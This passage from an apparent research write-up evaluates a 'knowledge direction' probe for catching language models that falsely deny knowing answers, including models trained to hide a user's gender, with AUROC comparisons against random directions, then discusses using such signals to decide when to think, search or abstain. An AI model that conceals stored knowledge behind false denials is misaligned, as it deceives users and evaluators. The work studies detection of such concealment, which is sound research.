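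They then applied it to denials that the models wrote themselves, some honest and some false. They kept only denials with the same wording, or for Gemma the same opening sentence, so the signal could not simply reflect differences in wording. For comparison, they scored 1,000 random directions on the same denials.

| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | Level that 97.5% of random directions fell below |
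|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely worked on Qwen, and did not work on Gemma, which had only 34 false denials to test. The honest and false denials answered different questions, so random directions could also do fairly well, and some of the knowledge direction's success may come from differences between the questions. When Al Zami and colleagues tested the knowledge direction on models trained to hide a user's gender, it did slightly better than random directions on Llama (0.861 against 0.824) and failed on Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

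This test also doesn't show how the direction would treat a fact that the model has stored but cannot recall. The direction separates questions that a model can easily answer from questions with no known answer, and such a fact lies between the two and could look like either. A signal for these facts might still miss a model that easily retrieves an answer and conceals it, or one that refuses before retrieving anything. Before relying on the signal, an evaluator would need to test it on models known to be concealing something, preferably in more than one way.

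### Deciding when to think, search or abstain

A more modest use of partial-access signals is to help a question-answering system decide whether to answer at once, think longer, search for the answer in documents, or abstain. For this purpose, a signal only has to predict errors, whether it reflects the model's memory or just the difficulty of the question. Xia and colleagues recommend measuring such signals from the model instead of asking it how confident it is. The two that need the least computation are a probe on hidden states and the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether it would recognise the answer. Each takes a single pass through the model. P(True) and the entropy of sampled answers predict failures better but need more computation.

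Thinking about every question takes a lot of compute, and Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models need it for only 10–20% of facts. A signal that separates stored from unstored answers would show where thinking is most likely to help, but a weak signal may have little effect on the decision to think. For the invented signal from before, the table shows how often thinking would correct a failure if it recovered half of the stored answers and let the model work out a tenth of the unstored ones.

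| Base rate | Corrected if the signal appears | Corrected if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 27% |
| 10% | 17% | 12% |

The base rate matters more than the signal in deciding whether a system should think. If thinking is worthwhile only when it corrects at least one failure in four, the system should always think at the higher base rate and never at the lower one. The signal would affect the decision only if the required success rate fell between the two figures in the same row. A system could learn a suitable rule from its own record of successes, much as Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when Claude should try again.

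Searching documents that contain the answer can correct a model's failure whether or not the model has stored that answer. Knowing whether the model has stored it is therefore most useful when searching is slow, expensive or impossible.

To decide when to abstain, a system needs the probability that its answer is right, so calibration matters as well as discrimination. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. An overconfident model would answer too often under this rule, even if it ranked its answers perfectly, so its developer would first have to correct its confidence using questions with known answers.
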